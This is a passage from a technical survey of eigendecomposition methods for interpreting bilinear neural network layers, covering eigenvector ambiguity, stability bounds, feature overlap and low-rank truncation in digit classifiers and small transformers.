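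A later paper, *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models* (Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues, 2025), avoids the tree by simplifying the whole network before choosing an output direction. Its algorithm works through the layers from input to output, rewriting each one so that its weights are orthonormal and moving the remainder into the next layer. It then works back from the output and finds, for the space between each pair of layers, the directions that most affect the tensor of the entire network. The computing time is proportional to the number of layers and to the fourth power of the hidden dimension, so it rises much faster with width than with depth.

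They applied this to a three-layer model with about 85% accuracy on house numbers. In the first two layers, about 90% of the weight (measured by the norm) was in interactions between a feature and the constant 1 that stands for the bias, which are linear. Decomposing each layer separately had not revealed this structure. Because the early layers were close to linear, they could compute the eigenvectors for each digit in the last layer and trace them back to the image with linear maps alone. The top positive eigenvector usually looks like a typical example of the digit, and the second like its most distinctive stroke. This shortcut ignores the remaining quadratic terms in the early layers, and other networks may not be as close to linear.

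### Finding output directions in the weights

If no meaningful output direction is available, the tensor itself can supply some. Pearce and colleagues flatten B into an ordinary matrix by writing out each slice B_k as one long row. With 10 outputs and 512 inputs, the flattened matrix has 10 rows and 262,144 columns. Its singular value decomposition (SVD), which works for matrices of any shape, is

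B = Σᵢ σᵢ uᵢ ⊗ Sᵢ.

The uᵢ are perpendicular unit output directions, each Sᵢ is a symmetric matrix of Frobenius norm one, and the σᵢ are positive weights in decreasing order. The interaction matrix for uᵢ is σᵢSᵢ, and we can compute its eigenvectors as usual. Since the squared Frobenius norm of a symmetric matrix is the sum of its squared eigenvalues, u₁ is the unit output direction whose interaction matrix has the largest such sum.

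This is also the direction along which the output would vary most if the inputs were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, because the variance of xᵀQx is then 2Σᵢλᵢ². Real images don't follow this distribution, so a direction that the SVD ranks highly may matter little on real data.

In an MNIST model, the first direction separates digits with a strong vertical stroke (1, 4 and 7) from those with a strong horizontal stroke (mainly 5). The second separates digits by the orientation of the stroke at the top. Some directions mostly reflect a single digit, such as 5 or 6, and the less important ones are hard to describe. Pearce and colleagues conclude that for MNIST these results aren't much easier to interpret than the eigenvectors for each digit. They expect the method to be more useful with many output classes, but also to take more computation.

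The softmax problem affects this method too. If all ten classes share a large common matrix, the first direction could raise every logit equally, which has no effect on predictions. In this model the first direction contrasts some digits with others, which suggests the common part was not dominant. Subtracting the mean slice before computing the SVD would prevent the problem.

### Putting the tensor back together

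Choosing one output direction discards most of the tensor, but a large enough set of directions retains everything. Let u₁, …, uₘ be directions that together span the output space, with interaction matrices Q₁, …, Qₘ, and let U be the matrix with the uₖ as its columns. The *pseudoinverse* U⁺ extends the idea of an inverse to matrices that aren't square. When the columns span the space, UU⁺ is the identity matrix, and

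B = Σₖ uₖ⁺ ⊗ Qₖ,

where uₖ⁺ is row k of U⁺. To check this, we can write out output a of the right-hand side. Each Qₖ is the sum of the slices B_b with weights U_bk, so the total weight on B_b is Σₖ U_bk U⁺_ka. This is an entry of UU⁺, so it is 1 if a = b and 0 otherwise.

The pseudoinverse prevents double counting when there are more directions than dimensions. Suppose a layer has two outputs and we choose the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), so that Q₃ = Q₁ + Q₂. The rows of U⁺ are (2, −1)/3, (−1, 2)/3 and (1, 1)/3, and the slice for the first output is

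(2Q₁ − Q₂ + Q₃)/3 = Q₁,

as it should be. Pearce and colleagues justify the recovery of each Qₖ by stating that uₖ·uₗ⁺ is 1 when k = l and 0 otherwise. This is true only if the directions are linearly independent. In the example, u₁·u₁⁺ is 2/3. The recovery still works, because the contributions of the overlapping directions make up the difference.

The reassembled tensor is exact, but the decomposition doesn't shorten its description. In the language model with 512 outputs, 512 independent directions would give 262,144 eigenvectors, and the 2,048 features of an SAE would give about a million. Eigenvectors for the same u are perpendicular, but those for different output directions can overlap, so the full collection contains many similar vectors.

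This overlap also makes it hard to influence one eigenvector without affecting others. To make an MNIST model classify images as a particular digit, Pearce and colleagues took a set of ten top positive eigenvectors and added a row of its pseudoinverse to the image as a mask. This row has a dot product of 1 with the chosen eigenvector and 0 with the other nine, whereas adding the eigenvector itself might also activate eigenvectors belonging to other digits. The mask for the digit 3 doesn't look like a 3, although the eigenvector does. Adding this mask reduced accuracy much more than adding the same mask with its pixels shuffled, even though the model had been trained on noisy images.

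## What the eigenvectors leave undetermined

The layer's weights and an output direction u determine the interaction matrix Q, but they don't always determine its eigenvectors. Sometimes many sets of eigenvectors describe the same function equally well. In other cases the eigenvectors are unique only because the method requires them to be perpendicular in the coordinates the analyst chose. Both problems limit what one can conclude from a picture of a single eigenvector.

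### The sign of an eigenvector

If q is an eigenvector of Q, then so is −q, and both have the same activation because λ(−q·x)² = λ(q·x)². *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning* (Lim, Robinson et al., 2022), which designs networks that take eigenvectors as inputs, notes that k eigenvectors allow 2ᵏ choices of sign. In the digit pictures, changing an eigenvector's sign swaps blue and red.

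For display, Pearce and colleagues chose the sign that makes the blue part resemble the images that activate the eigenvector most. This makes the pictures easier to read, but the red part still matters just as much to the activation. Suppose that the blue pattern p and the red pattern n are unit vectors on separate pixels, so that q = (p − n)/√2. An image that contains the blue pattern in amount a and the red one in amount b has the activation

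λ(a − b)²/2.

If each amount is either 0 or 1, the activation is λ/2 when exactly one pattern is present and zero when both or neither are. This matches the truth table of "exclusive or" (XOR), and Pearce and colleagues call the response XOR-like.

A single eigenvector can therefore have two meanings. In the June 2024 digit model, the blue and red parts of the second positive eigenvector for the digit 1 resemble 1s with different slants. A handwritten 1 has only one slant, so the two parts rarely cancel, and the eigenvector responds to either slant. An interpretation based only on the blue part would miss the 1s that match the red part.

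Pearce and colleagues expect this kind of mixing to be more common in other data. If every digit in the dataset filled only one quadrant of the image, they would expect single eigenvectors to contain patterns for all four quadrants. A short calculation shows how this could happen. Let p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄ be unit vectors for the patterns in the four quadrants, and suppose the output should be 1 for each of them. Four eigenvectors with eigenvalue 1, one per pattern, would do this. But so would the single eigenvector

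q = (p₁ − p₂ + p₃ − p₄)/2

with eigenvalue 4, since (q·pₖ)² = ¼ for every pattern. These two solutions differ only on images with several patterns at once, and the dataset has none. The inputs of a language model are sparse in a similar way, because only a few of the many possible words and features are present at a time. The top eigenvector for "swim", which responded both to "love to" and to putting on clothes, may be a case of this.

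*Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* notes that ignoring the sign suits networks in which w and −w represent the same concept, for which an ordinary sparse autoencoder would need two features. But if w represents positive sentiment and −w negative sentiment, an eigenvector along w responds equally to both. Biases can prevent this by adding an offset before the squaring.

### Equal eigenvalues

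The quadratic form x₁² + x₂² has the identity matrix as its interaction matrix, and every direction in the plane is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. For any angle t,

(x₁ cos t + x₂ sin t)² + (x₂ cos t − x₁ sin t)² = x₁² + x₂².

Software returns one pair of perpendicular directions, but the function doesn't determine which pair. A tiny change to the matrix can produce a different pair. Adding 0.001 to the first diagonal entry makes the eigenvectors the coordinate axes, while adding 0.001 to both off-diagonal entries instead makes them (1, 1) and (1, −1). *Learning Laplacian Positional Encodings for Heterophilous Graphs* (2025) uses a similar example and points out that the eigenvectors still span nearly the same subspace after any small change.

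The function does determine this subspace. Let the columns of V be orthonormal eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue λ. As Lim and colleagues explain, every other orthonormal basis of the subspace has the form VR, where R is an orthogonal matrix (a rotation or reflection), and

(VR)(VR)ᵀ = VRRᵀVᵀ = VVᵀ.

Suppose the columns of V are orthonormal eigenvectors that share the eigenvalue λ. The matrix VVᵀ projects an input x onto the subspace they span, and it is the same for every choice of orthonormal basis. Together the eigenvectors contribute λ|VVᵀx|² to the output. This contribution depends only on the length of the input's component in the subspace, so we can't tell from the eigendecomposition which directions within the subspace are the features.

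Trained weights rarely produce an exact tie, except at zero, where the choice of eigenvectors makes no difference to the output. But symmetry in a task can produce ties in the ideal solution. Nema and colleagues trained networks to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 97, so the sum starts again from 0 after 96. For a given answer k, an ideal table of scores has a 1 wherever a + b equals k and a 0 elsewhere. Multiplying a vector by this table swaps its entries for a and k − a, so for the answer 10 it swaps the entries for 3 and 7. The table therefore has the eigenvalue 1 with multiplicity 49 and the eigenvalue −1 with multiplicity 48.

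Nema and colleagues use a Fourier transform to look for waves in the learned tables. Suitably placed cosine and sine waves are eigenvectors of the ideal table, but so is a vector with a 1 at the positions for 3 and 7 and zeros elsewhere. The waves suggest that the network calculates with frequencies, whereas the pairs suggest that it memorized a list, and the table for one answer can't show which it does. Comparing the tables for all 97 answers is more informative, because the waves of a given frequency span the same plane in every table, while the pairs are different for each answer.

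### Nearly equal eigenvalues

The problem doesn't require an exact tie. The matrix [ 1.01 0 ; 0 1.00 ] has its top eigenvector along the first axis. If we change both off-diagonal entries to 0.01, the output changes by at most 0.01 for any input of length one. But the new matrix,

[ 1.01 0.01 ; 0.01 1.00 ],

has its top eigenvector about 32 degrees from the axis. Two layers with almost the same function can therefore have very different eigenvector pictures.

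Although the interaction matrix has no measurement error, it can still change slightly if training continues, if someone rounds the weights to save memory, or if a second sparse autoencoder gives a slightly different u for the same feature. A theorem that Davis and Kahan published in 1970 limits how far the eigenvectors can turn. Yu, Wang and Samworth (2014), in *A useful variant of the Davis–Kahan theorem for statisticians*, give a version that is easy to apply. Suppose that Q changes to Q̂, and let θ be the angle between their eigenvectors for the j-th highest eigenvalue. Then

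sin θ ≤ 2‖Q̂ − Q‖ / min(λⱼ₋₁ − λⱼ, λⱼ − λⱼ₊₁).

The norm ‖Q̂ − Q‖ is the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference between the matrices, and the denominator is the gap between λⱼ and its nearest neighbor. The highest and lowest eigenvalues each have only one neighbor. *Spectral Methods for Data Science* (2020) likens the size of the change to noise and the gap to signal strength. The usual form of the theorem involves the eigenvalues of both matrices, but this version uses only the gaps between the original matrix's eigenvalues. An analyst with a single trained network can therefore check how sensitive its eigenvectors are.

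In the example, the change has norm 0.01 and the gap is also 0.01, so the theorem's bound on the sine of the rotation angle is 2. A sine never exceeds 1, so this bound doesn't restrict the rotation. If the first diagonal entry were 1.5, the gap would be 0.5 and the bound would limit the rotation to 2.3 degrees, while the actual rotation would be 1.1 degrees.

A change slightly larger than half the gap can swap the order of two eigenvectors. Replacing the diagonal entries 1.01 and 1.00 with 1.0049 and 1.0051 moves the top eigenvector from one axis to the other. Yu and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that the factor of 2 in the bound can't be reduced.

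Most changes to a matrix alter its eigenvectors less than the worst case would. Tran and Vu (2025), in *Davis-Kahan Theorem under a moderate gap condition*, derive a better bound for changes that are unrelated to the original matrix, as rounding errors probably are. However, *Equivariant and Stable Positional Encoding for More Powerful Graph Neural Networks* (2022) proves that when the gap between eigenvalues is small, some tiny change to the matrix will alter the eigenvectors considerably.

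One should check the gaps between eigenvalues before interpreting individual eigenvectors. The gaps are differences between signed eigenvalues, so eigenvalues of similar size but opposite sign need not be close. The two main eigenvalues of the negation circuit, for example, are at opposite ends of the spectrum, so a small change to the matrix won't mix their eigenvectors. But if the 510 smaller eigenvalues were spread between −0.3 and 0.3, the average gap would be only about 0.001, and there would be little point in interpreting their eigenvectors one by one.

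Eigenvectors with nearly equal eigenvalues are better treated as a group. For a group of d neighboring eigenvectors, Yu and colleagues prove that

√(sin²θ₁ + … + sin²θ_d) ≤ 2√d ‖Q̂ − Q‖ / gap,

where the θs are the angles between the old and new subspaces. The gap is now the distance from the group to the nearest eigenvalue outside it. Gaps within the group don't matter, so the subspace can be stable even when no single eigenvector in it is.

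The top two eigenvectors of one function that Berkes and Wiskott analyzed were striped patches a quarter of a cycle apart, and their eigenvalues differed by only 0.02. Adding an off-diagonal entry of 0.01 between them would rotate the top eigenvector by 22.5 degrees, which would shift its stripes by a sixteenth of a cycle. The exact position of the stripes therefore means very little. Their spacing and orientation are more reliable, because they are the same in every linear combination of the two patches.

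### Features that overlap

A wide gap makes an eigenvector stable, but the eigenvector may still not correspond to a feature. Suppose that a layer's output is the sum of the squares of two features, whose directions a and b are unit vectors with a·b = 0.6. They are 53 degrees apart, and the interaction matrix is Q = aaᵀ + bbᵀ. Multiplying it by the sum and the difference of the two vectors gives

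Q(a + b) = 1.6(a + b) and Q(a − b) = 0.4(a − b).

The eigenvectors point along a + b and a − b, so the decomposition returns neither a nor b. A picture of a + b would look like a blend of the two features, and a picture of a − b would show how they differ. The table gives the eigenvector activations for three inputs.

| Input | Eigenvector along a + b | Eigenvector along a − b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
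| a | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| b | 1.28 | 0.08 | 1.36 |
| a and b together | 5.12 | 0 | 5.12 |

Each eigenvector responds equally strongly to a and b. The dot products of a and b with a − b have opposite signs, but squaring removes the difference. A researcher who tried to interpret these eigenvectors by listing their activations could not tell the two features apart.

Dropping the requirement that the vectors be perpendicular wouldn't by itself solve this, since infinitely many other pairs of squares also add up to Q. Even the number of features can be ambiguous. Three unit vectors in a plane, each 120 degrees from the others, have squares that add up to 1.5(x₁² + x₂²), the same sum as two perpendicular features each with weight 1.5. An interaction matrix also has no more eigenvectors than the layer has input dimensions, so a network with more features than dimensions can't have a separate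 eigenvector for each feature.

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) distinguishes overlap from rotation using two perpendicular features in a two-neuron layer. After a 45-degree rotation, each neuron responds to both features, but the features are still perpendicular, and rotating back recovers them exactly. Eigenvectors can undo this rotation if the output is a weighted sum of the squared features with different weights, but not if it depends on the features' product. In the AND examined earlier, for instance, the eigenvectors were again the sum and difference of the features.

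How far the eigenvectors are from the features also depends on the weights. Suppose two features overlap slightly, with a·b = 0.05. If their squares have weights 1 and 0.5, each eigenvector is within 6 degrees of a different feature. If the weights are equal, the eigenvectors are again the sum and difference of the features, however small the overlap.

It isn't clear how much the features of language models overlap. A common view is that networks keep their features nearly perpendicular to limit interference. *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025) argues instead that features can overlap because their meanings are related, and suggests that forcing them to be perpendicular may distort the concepts. If this is right, eigenvectors will do worst at separating closely related features.

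Pearce and colleagues recognized the problem in both of their 2024 papers. In June, they wrote that a feature might be split among several eigenvectors, or that an eigenvector might make sense only together with others that are often active at the same time. They left the study of these combinations to future work and concluded that eigendecomposition alone would not be enough to find features with a single meaning. In October, they added that when many eigenvalues are large, "the orthogonality between eigenvectors may limit their interpretability". They suggested instead learning a sparse dictionary from the bilinear tensor, whose directions wouldn't have to be perpendicular.

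Nema and colleagues derive that the perpendicular components of Q grow independently during training. These components are the singular vectors of the target matrix, which are perpendicular by definition, so their independent growth does not show that the eigenvectors are the underlying features. If the target is aaᵀ + bbᵀ, the components that grow independently are a + b and a − b. Deleting either one leaves the other unchanged but does not remove the feature b. For example, deleting a − b leaves a response of 1.28 to both a and b.

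### The choice of coordinates

Whether two directions are perpendicular depends on the coordinates. If we describe the input with new coordinates y, where x = Ty for an invertible matrix T, the interaction matrix Q becomes TᵀQT. When T is a rotation, the eigenvalues stay the same and the eigenvectors rotate. Other changes of coordinates can alter both. Only the numbers of positive, negative and zero eigenvalues are certain to stay the same, according to Sylvester's law of inertia (1852). The function alone therefore determines whether the output is a bowl, a trough or a saddle, but the directions of its axes also depend on the coordinates we choose for the input.

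For example, the form 3s² + t² has the eigenvalues 3 and 1, which are far apart. If we rescale s to s′ = √3 s, the same function becomes s′² + t². The eigenvalues are now equal, so the eigenvectors are no longer unique.

This affects the digit pictures, which show Eᵀqᵢ for eigenvectors computed after the embedding x = Ez of an image z. We could instead decompose EᵀQE, which describes the same function in terms of pixels. Take an "image" with just two pixels, an embedding that doubles the second, and Q = [ 2 1 ; 1 2 ]. Decomposing Q gives the score as

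1.5(z₁ + 2z₂)² + 0.5(z₁ − 2z₂)²,

and decomposing EᵀQE = [ 2 2 ; 2 8 ] gives it as approximately

0.72(z₁ + 3.3z₂)² + 0.12(3.3z₁ − z₂)².

Both formulas are exact for every image, apart from rounding, and both have two positive terms, as Sylvester's law requires. But one formula uses the pictures (1, 2) and (1, −2), while the other uses (1, 3.3) and (3.3, −1).

The pixel version has the advantage of depending only on what the classifier computes. If we replace E with TE, W with WT⁻¹ and V with VT⁻¹, where T is an invertible matrix, the classifier gives the same scores, but Q and its eigenvectors change, and the pictures generally change too. So the pictures that Pearce and colleagues display depend partly on how training divided the computation between the embedding and the bilinear layer. Weight decay and noise limit this freedom, because most choices of T change the size of the weights or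 the effect of the noise.

Pixel values are only one reasonable choice of coordinates, and dividing each pixel by its standard deviation would give another set of eigenvectors. In spike-triggered covariance, the experimenter resolves this ambiguity by using stimuli that vary equally in every direction. One could rescale a layer's inputs to vary equally in every direction too, but the eigenvectors would then depend on the data as well as the weights.

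### Agreement between training runs

If the eigenvectors were mostly arbitrary, networks trained from different random starting weights should have different ones. In June, Pearce and colleagues tested this with their digit models, training five models of each size. They took the positive eigenvectors of a model with an embedding dimension of 300 and looked for the most similar eigenvector in each of several other models. They compared the eigenvectors in pixel coordinates because the internal coordinates of separately trained models are unrelated. In models of the same size, the best match had a cosine similarity of about 0.9 for roughly the top five eigenvectors of each digit. In much smaller models, with an embedding dimension of 30, the similarity was between 0.5 and 0.6 for the top eigenvectors.

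Searching for the best match makes agreement easier to find. In October, Pearce and colleagues instead compared eigenvectors of the same rank in models of the same size, so two eigenvectors that swapped ranks would count as a disagreement. The top eigenvectors still had a similarity between 0.8 and 0.9 when averaged over all digits, and it was generally higher in larger models.

A cosine similarity of 0.9 corresponds to an angle of 26 degrees, and 0.8 to 37 degrees, so the eigenvectors are similar but not identical. For images of random pixels, the best match would have a similarity of about 0.1. The proper baseline is higher, because the eigenvectors are fairly smooth and concentrate on the same part of the image. Even so, a similarity of 0.9 is hard to explain by chance.

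These results are good evidence that near-ties aren't a serious problem for the top eigenvectors. If the highest eigenvalues were nearly equal, separate runs would often have their eigenvectors at different angles within the same subspace, even if the models computed almost the same function. Where eigenvectors from different runs have low similarity, the models may still have learned the same subspace. Checking this requires comparing whole subspaces. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* did this for autoencoders and found that the subspaces agreed far better than the individual latents.

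Agreement between runs doesn't show that the eigenvectors are features. Every model that learned aaᵀ + bbᵀ would have an eigenvector along a + b, and every digit model might similarly combine two slants of the digit 1 in one eigenvector. The runs also shared an architecture and a training method, so any bias from the choice of coordinates could affect them all in the same way. Pearce and colleagues note that many different sets of weights perform equally well, and suggest that regularization helps training find the more interpretable ones. The eigenvectors of the digit models are reproducible for a given training method, but might look different under another.

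### Adversarial masks

Pearce and colleagues also used the eigenvectors to construct masks that make a model misclassify images. They computed the masks from the weights alone, with no training and no test images, and used a pseudoinverse because eigenvectors for different digits overlap.

With two eigenvectors we can write the result down. Suppose that a belongs to the digit 3, b belongs to another digit, and a·b = 0.6. The mask for a is

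m = (a − 0.6b)/0.64,

which has a dot product of 1 with a and 0 with b. It removes the part of a that overlaps with b, so it need not look like a. This explains why the mask for 3 didn't resemble a 3. The mask also has to be longer than a, with a length of 1.25 for this overlap and 2.3 for an overlap of 0.9. Eigenvectors that overlap heavily are therefore harder to activate separately.

The arbitrary sign of the eigenvector matters here. If an image has the dot product s with an eigenvector, adding t times its mask changes the activation by

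λ(2st + t²).

If the eigenvalue is positive, this is negative when t and s have opposite signs and |t| < 2|s|. A weak mask with the wrong sign therefore lowers the score it should raise.

The masks lowered the model's accuracy and made it choose the intended digit more often. Ilyas and colleagues proposed in 2019 that adversarial examples exploit patterns that predict the correct label in the data but are easily disturbed by small changes to the input. Pearce and colleagues describe their masks as a toy version of this effect.

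The masks show that the eigenvectors affect the model's decisions. A mask isn't perfectly selective, because the pseudoinverse uses only ten eigenvectors and each digit has hundreds, counting those with negative eigenvalues. A direction can also have a strong effect on the output without being a feature. In the layer with interaction matrix aaᵀ + bbᵀ, a unit-length input along the feature a gives an output of 1.36, while one along a + b, which is not a feature, gives 1.6.

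## Low-rank truncation and how well it works

A layer with 512 inputs has up to 512 eigenvectors for each output direction, too many to interpret one by one. Truncation keeps only the k eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in magnitude. This is useful if the sum over those k eigenvectors still gives nearly the same output.

### The error bound

Number the eigenvalues so that |λ₁| ≥ |λ₂| ≥ …, whatever their signs. The truncated matrix is

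Q_k = λ₁q₁q₁ᵀ + … + λ_k q_k q_kᵀ.

According to the Eckart–Young theorem (1936), no matrix of rank k is closer to Q in the Frobenius norm. The same is true if we measure distance by the largest absolute eigenvalue of the difference, which here is |λ_{k+1}|. This limits the error in the output:

|xᵀQx − xᵀQ_k x| = |Σ_{i>k} λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²| ≤ |λ_{k+1}| |x|².

The inequality holds because the squared components of x along all the eigenvectors add up to |x|². It becomes an equality when x lies along q_{k+1}, so the bound can't be any tighter.

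Suppose the eigenvalues are 5, −2 and 1, and we keep only the first. For an input of length one, the dropped terms sum to between −2 and 1, so the error is at most 2.

The bound holds for every possible input, including untested ones. Pearce and colleagues suggest that bounds on the weights left out of an explanation could lead to better safety guarantees. Many transformers normalize the vector that enters the MLP layer, which fixes its length and makes the bound a single number.

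### Ranking by eigenvalue or by activation

The theorem treats all input directions alike, but real inputs don't. If they rarely have a large component along an eigenvector, dropping it does little harm even if its eigenvalue is large. Let C be the average of xxᵀ over the inputs that actually occur, also known as their second-moment matrix. The average contribution of an eigenvector is then

E[λᵢ(qᵢ·x)²] = λᵢ qᵢᵀ E[xxᵀ] qᵢ = λᵢ qᵢᵀCqᵢ.

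The two rankings agree if C is a multiple of the identity matrix. Otherwise they can be completely different, as in this made-up example:

| Eigenvalue λᵢ | Average of (qᵢ·x)² | Average contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| −2 | 1 | −2 |
| 1 | 3 | 3 |

Ranking by eigenvalue puts 4 first, while ranking by average contribution puts it last. In June 2024, Pearce and colleagues chose which digit pictures to show by average activation but truncated the model by eigenvalue magnitude.

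A large average contribution doesn't always mean that an eigenvector matters. If it contributes 3 to every input, we could replace it with a constant. Dropped terms can also cancel each other. Let R = Q − Q_k be the part we drop. If the inputs are Gaussian with mean zero, the mean squared error is

E[(xᵀRx)²] = (tr RC)² + 2 tr(RCRC),

where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. This follows from a standard rule for Gaussian moments, which *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* gives in a form that also covers inputs with a nonzero mean. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues extend the idea to whole networks: for Gaussian inputs with variance 1 in every direction, they compute the average agreement between two networks' outputs directly from the weights.

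For such inputs C is the identity matrix, and the error is the square of the sum of the dropped eigenvalues plus twice the sum of their squares. Even here, keeping the eigenvalues that are largest in magnitude isn't always best. If the eigenvalues are −1.1, 1 and 1 and we can keep only one, keeping −1.1 leaves an error of 2² + 2(1 + 1) = 8. Keeping one of the 1s leaves (−0.1)² + 2(1.21 + 1) = 4.43, because the dropped eigenvalues nearly cancel in the sum. If we can also add a constant to the output, the squared sum disappears and keeping −1.1 is best, with an error of 4 compared with 4.42.

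The best rank-k approximation for Gaussian inputs, with a constant allowed, comes from truncating C^½QC^½ instead of Q. But this brings back the dependence on data that the method was meant to avoid. For example, if the black diamond that triggers the house-number classifier's hidden response never appears in the data used to compute C, a data-weighted ranking can discard the mechanism that responds to it, even when its eigenvalue is large enough for ranking by eigenvalue to keep it.

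### Eigenvectors that cancel

In the June digit model, the first positive eigenvector for the digit 1 responds most strongly to images of 4s, and the first negative one probably cancels this response. Suppose the two contribute 3 and −3 for a particular 4. Keeping both or dropping both causes no error, but keeping only one causes an error of 3. Adding an eigenvector can therefore make the output worse for some inputs, even though the worst-case error bound never rises.

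The same thing happens with an AND of two features. Without the negative eigenvector, one feature by itself gives ¼ instead of 0. For products like this, it makes sense to keep or drop the two eigenvectors together.

*Bilinear Convolution Decomposition for Causal RL Interpretability* (Oozeer, Erisken and Rigg, 2024) tested this in a network trained to guide a mouse through mazes to a piece of cheese. The network used bilinear convolution layers, which multiply the outputs of two small filters at every position in the image. Each output channel is a single product, like one hidden neuron, so its interaction matrix has one positive eigenvalue and one negative eigenvalue, and the rest are zero.

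The researchers kept the top k eigenvectors for every channel in all the convolution layers and ran the agent in 20 mazes, with a limit of 200 steps. Each channel had only two eigenvectors, so keeping two necessarily restored full performance. With one, the agent still solved the mazes but made some wrong moves and took longer, and with none it failed. The experiment confirms that the positive and negative eigenvectors work together, but it doesn't show that the layers have low rank in any interesting sense.

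### Accuracy of truncated image classifiers

The June digit model has 300 eigenvectors per digit. Pearce and colleagues kept only the top k for each digit and measured accuracy on validation images. Keeping ten per digit, including those with positive and negative eigenvalues, lowered accuracy by less than 1%. The drop in accuracy shrank roughly exponentially as they kept more. This is strong evidence that a small part of the spectrum accounts for most of this model's accuracy.

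In October, Pearce and colleagues repeated the test on models with embedding dimensions from 30 to 1,000, training five of each size. Keeping the same small number of eigenvectors gave similar accuracy at every size. They report that keeping only a "handful" of eigenvectors per digit lowers accuracy by about 0.01%.

That figure is hard to check. MNIST has 10,000 test images, so 0.01% is one image, and the lowest value marked on their plot of accuracy loss is 0.1%. They also don't say how many eigenvectors they mean by a handful. The June result is less impressive but more precise.

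The truncated classifier does much better than the error bound guarantees. For the digit 5, the October paper shows four positive and four negative eigenvalues, with magnitudes from 0.18 down to about 0.10. Keeping seven eigenvectors therefore lowers the bound only from 0.18|x|² to about 0.10|x|². The actual error is smaller because real images don't point along the strongest dropped eigenvector, and many small positive and negative terms partly cancel.

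Accuracy is also a forgiving measure, since it depends only on which logit is highest. Consider again the two-class example with logits 3x₁² and 3x₂², in which adding 4x₁x₂ to both changes no prediction. The original logits have one eigenvector each, so keeping one per class is exact. After the addition, the top eigenvectors give

0.8(2x₁ + x₂)² and 0.8(x₁ + 2x₂)².

After truncation, the difference between the two logits is 2.4(x₁² − x₂²) instead of 3(x₁² − x₂²). The classifier still always picks the right class, but its log odds are 20% too small. Truncation can therefore affect two classifiers differently even if they make identical predictions. Subtracting the mean interaction matrix before truncating would prevent this.

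Success rate in the maze was also a lenient measure, since an agent can apparently make quite a few mistakes and still find the cheese. Oozeer and colleagues decomposed the agent's final fully connected layer along the output direction for each action. The spectrum had one very large positive eigenvalue and many others that were far from negligible, yet keeping one eigenvector per action preserved a success rate near 100%. But the agent could also solve the mazes, in more steps, with the last convolution layer removed entirely.

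### Weight decay and noise

How well truncation works depends partly on how the model was trained. To count the important eigenvalues without choosing a cutoff, Pearce and colleagues compute

(Σ|λᵢ|)² / Σλᵢ².

If ten eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the result is 10. But the measure is sensitive to long tails. One eigenvalue of 1 and 500 of 0.01 give a count of about 34, even though one eigenvector dominates.

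The digit models were trained with varying amounts of weight decay and input noise. Weight decay left fewer eigenvectors to inspect, mainly by pushing the long tail of small eigenvalues toward zero, and had little effect on the top eigenvectors.

The October paper contradicts itself on how input noise affects rank. The main text states that more noise produces "a lower-rank eigenvalue spectrum" and refers to an appendix for the evidence. But according to the appendix, noise increases the number of important eigenvectors, while making each one more specialized, so that it uses fewer pixels.

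The mistake may come from the appendix's figure, whose caption swaps the two panels. As their titles state, one panel shows the number of important eigenvalues and the other shows the number of important pixels in the top eigenvectors. A reader who followed the caption would mistake the fall in the number of pixels for a fall in rank.

A short calculation also supports the appendix. Recall that a layer can detect four patterns in different quadrants of an image either with one combined eigenvector of eigenvalue 4 or with four separate ones of eigenvalue 1. If we add Gaussian noise of variance σ² to every coordinate of the layer's input, the variance of the output is

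4σ²|Qx|² + 2σ⁴Σλᵢ².

When x is one of the patterns, |Qx|² is 4 for the combined eigenvector and 1 for the separate ones. Σλᵢ² is 16 for the combined eigenvector and 4 for the separate ones. The combined solution is therefore four times as noisy, so training with noise should favor the separate eigenvectors.

Weight decay has the opposite effect. If one neuron computes λ(q·x)², the lengths of w, v and p must multiply to λ, and the sum of their squares is smallest when all three are equal, which gives 3λ^(2/3). This minimum is about 7.6 for the combined eigenvector and 12 in total for the four separate ones, so weight decay favors the combination. Both calculations are only rough guides, because real classifiers have ten outputs that share neurons, and the October models had noise added to the image rather than to the layer's input.

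Theory about ordinary weight matrices also suggests that weight decay lowers rank. *Manifold Projection and Iterative Autoencoder Refinement for Masked Language Modeling* (2026) cites a proof that weight decay lowers a matrix's stable rank, which is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest squared singular value. In deep linear networks, weight decay can reduce every weight matrix to rank one. If W has rank r, an interaction matrix has rank at most 2r, so low-rank weights lead to low-rank interaction matrices.

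The digit models in both 2024 papers used fairly strong weight decay, 0.5 in June and usually 1.0 in October. With the weakest weight decay, the October count reached well over 100. Randomly shifting the training images also raised the rank. The low rank of these models is therefore partly a result of the training setup.

### SAE features in language models

Pearce and colleagues also tested truncation in three bilinear transformers. One was the six-layer, 33-million-parameter model trained on children's stories. The other two were trained on web text; one had 12 layers and 162 million parameters, and the other had 16 layers and 335 million. In each model, they trained a sparse autoencoder (SAE) on the output of an MLP layer about two-thirds of the way through.

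Each SAE feature's encoder vector served as the output direction u. The truncated sum over the top k eigenvectors of the feature's interaction matrix was then correlated with the feature's true activation, using only inputs for which the feature was active.

With one eigenvector, the average correlation was about 0.65, and it rose steadily with more eigenvectors. With two, most features had a correlation above 0.75. In a random sample of nine features from the largest model, the correlations ranged from 0.46 to 0.96, and seven were above 0.75. The low correlations were mostly for weakly active features.

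These results are better than they may seem. If the inputs were Gaussian with equal variance in every direction, the correlation between the truncated and full outputs would be

√((λ₁² + … + λ_k²) / Σλᵢ²).

In a random symmetric matrix with 512 rows, the top two eigenvalues account for only about 1.6% of the sum of squares, so the correlation would be about 0.13. The weights of a trained layer are far from random in this respect.

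The negation circuit suggests that the inputs also help low-rank truncation work. Its interaction matrix has two large eigenvalues, 0.62 and −0.66, and Pearce and colleagues compared its spectrum with that of a random matrix whose entries have the same standard deviation. If that standard deviation is about 0.004, as it is for the interactions between SAE features, the random eigenvalues would reach only about ±0.18. The two large eigenvalues would then make up roughly 20% of the sum of squares, giving a correlation of about 0.44 for Gaussian inputs. The measured correlation over all inputs was 0.66, so real inputs seem to activate the top eigenvectors more than Gaussian inputs would.

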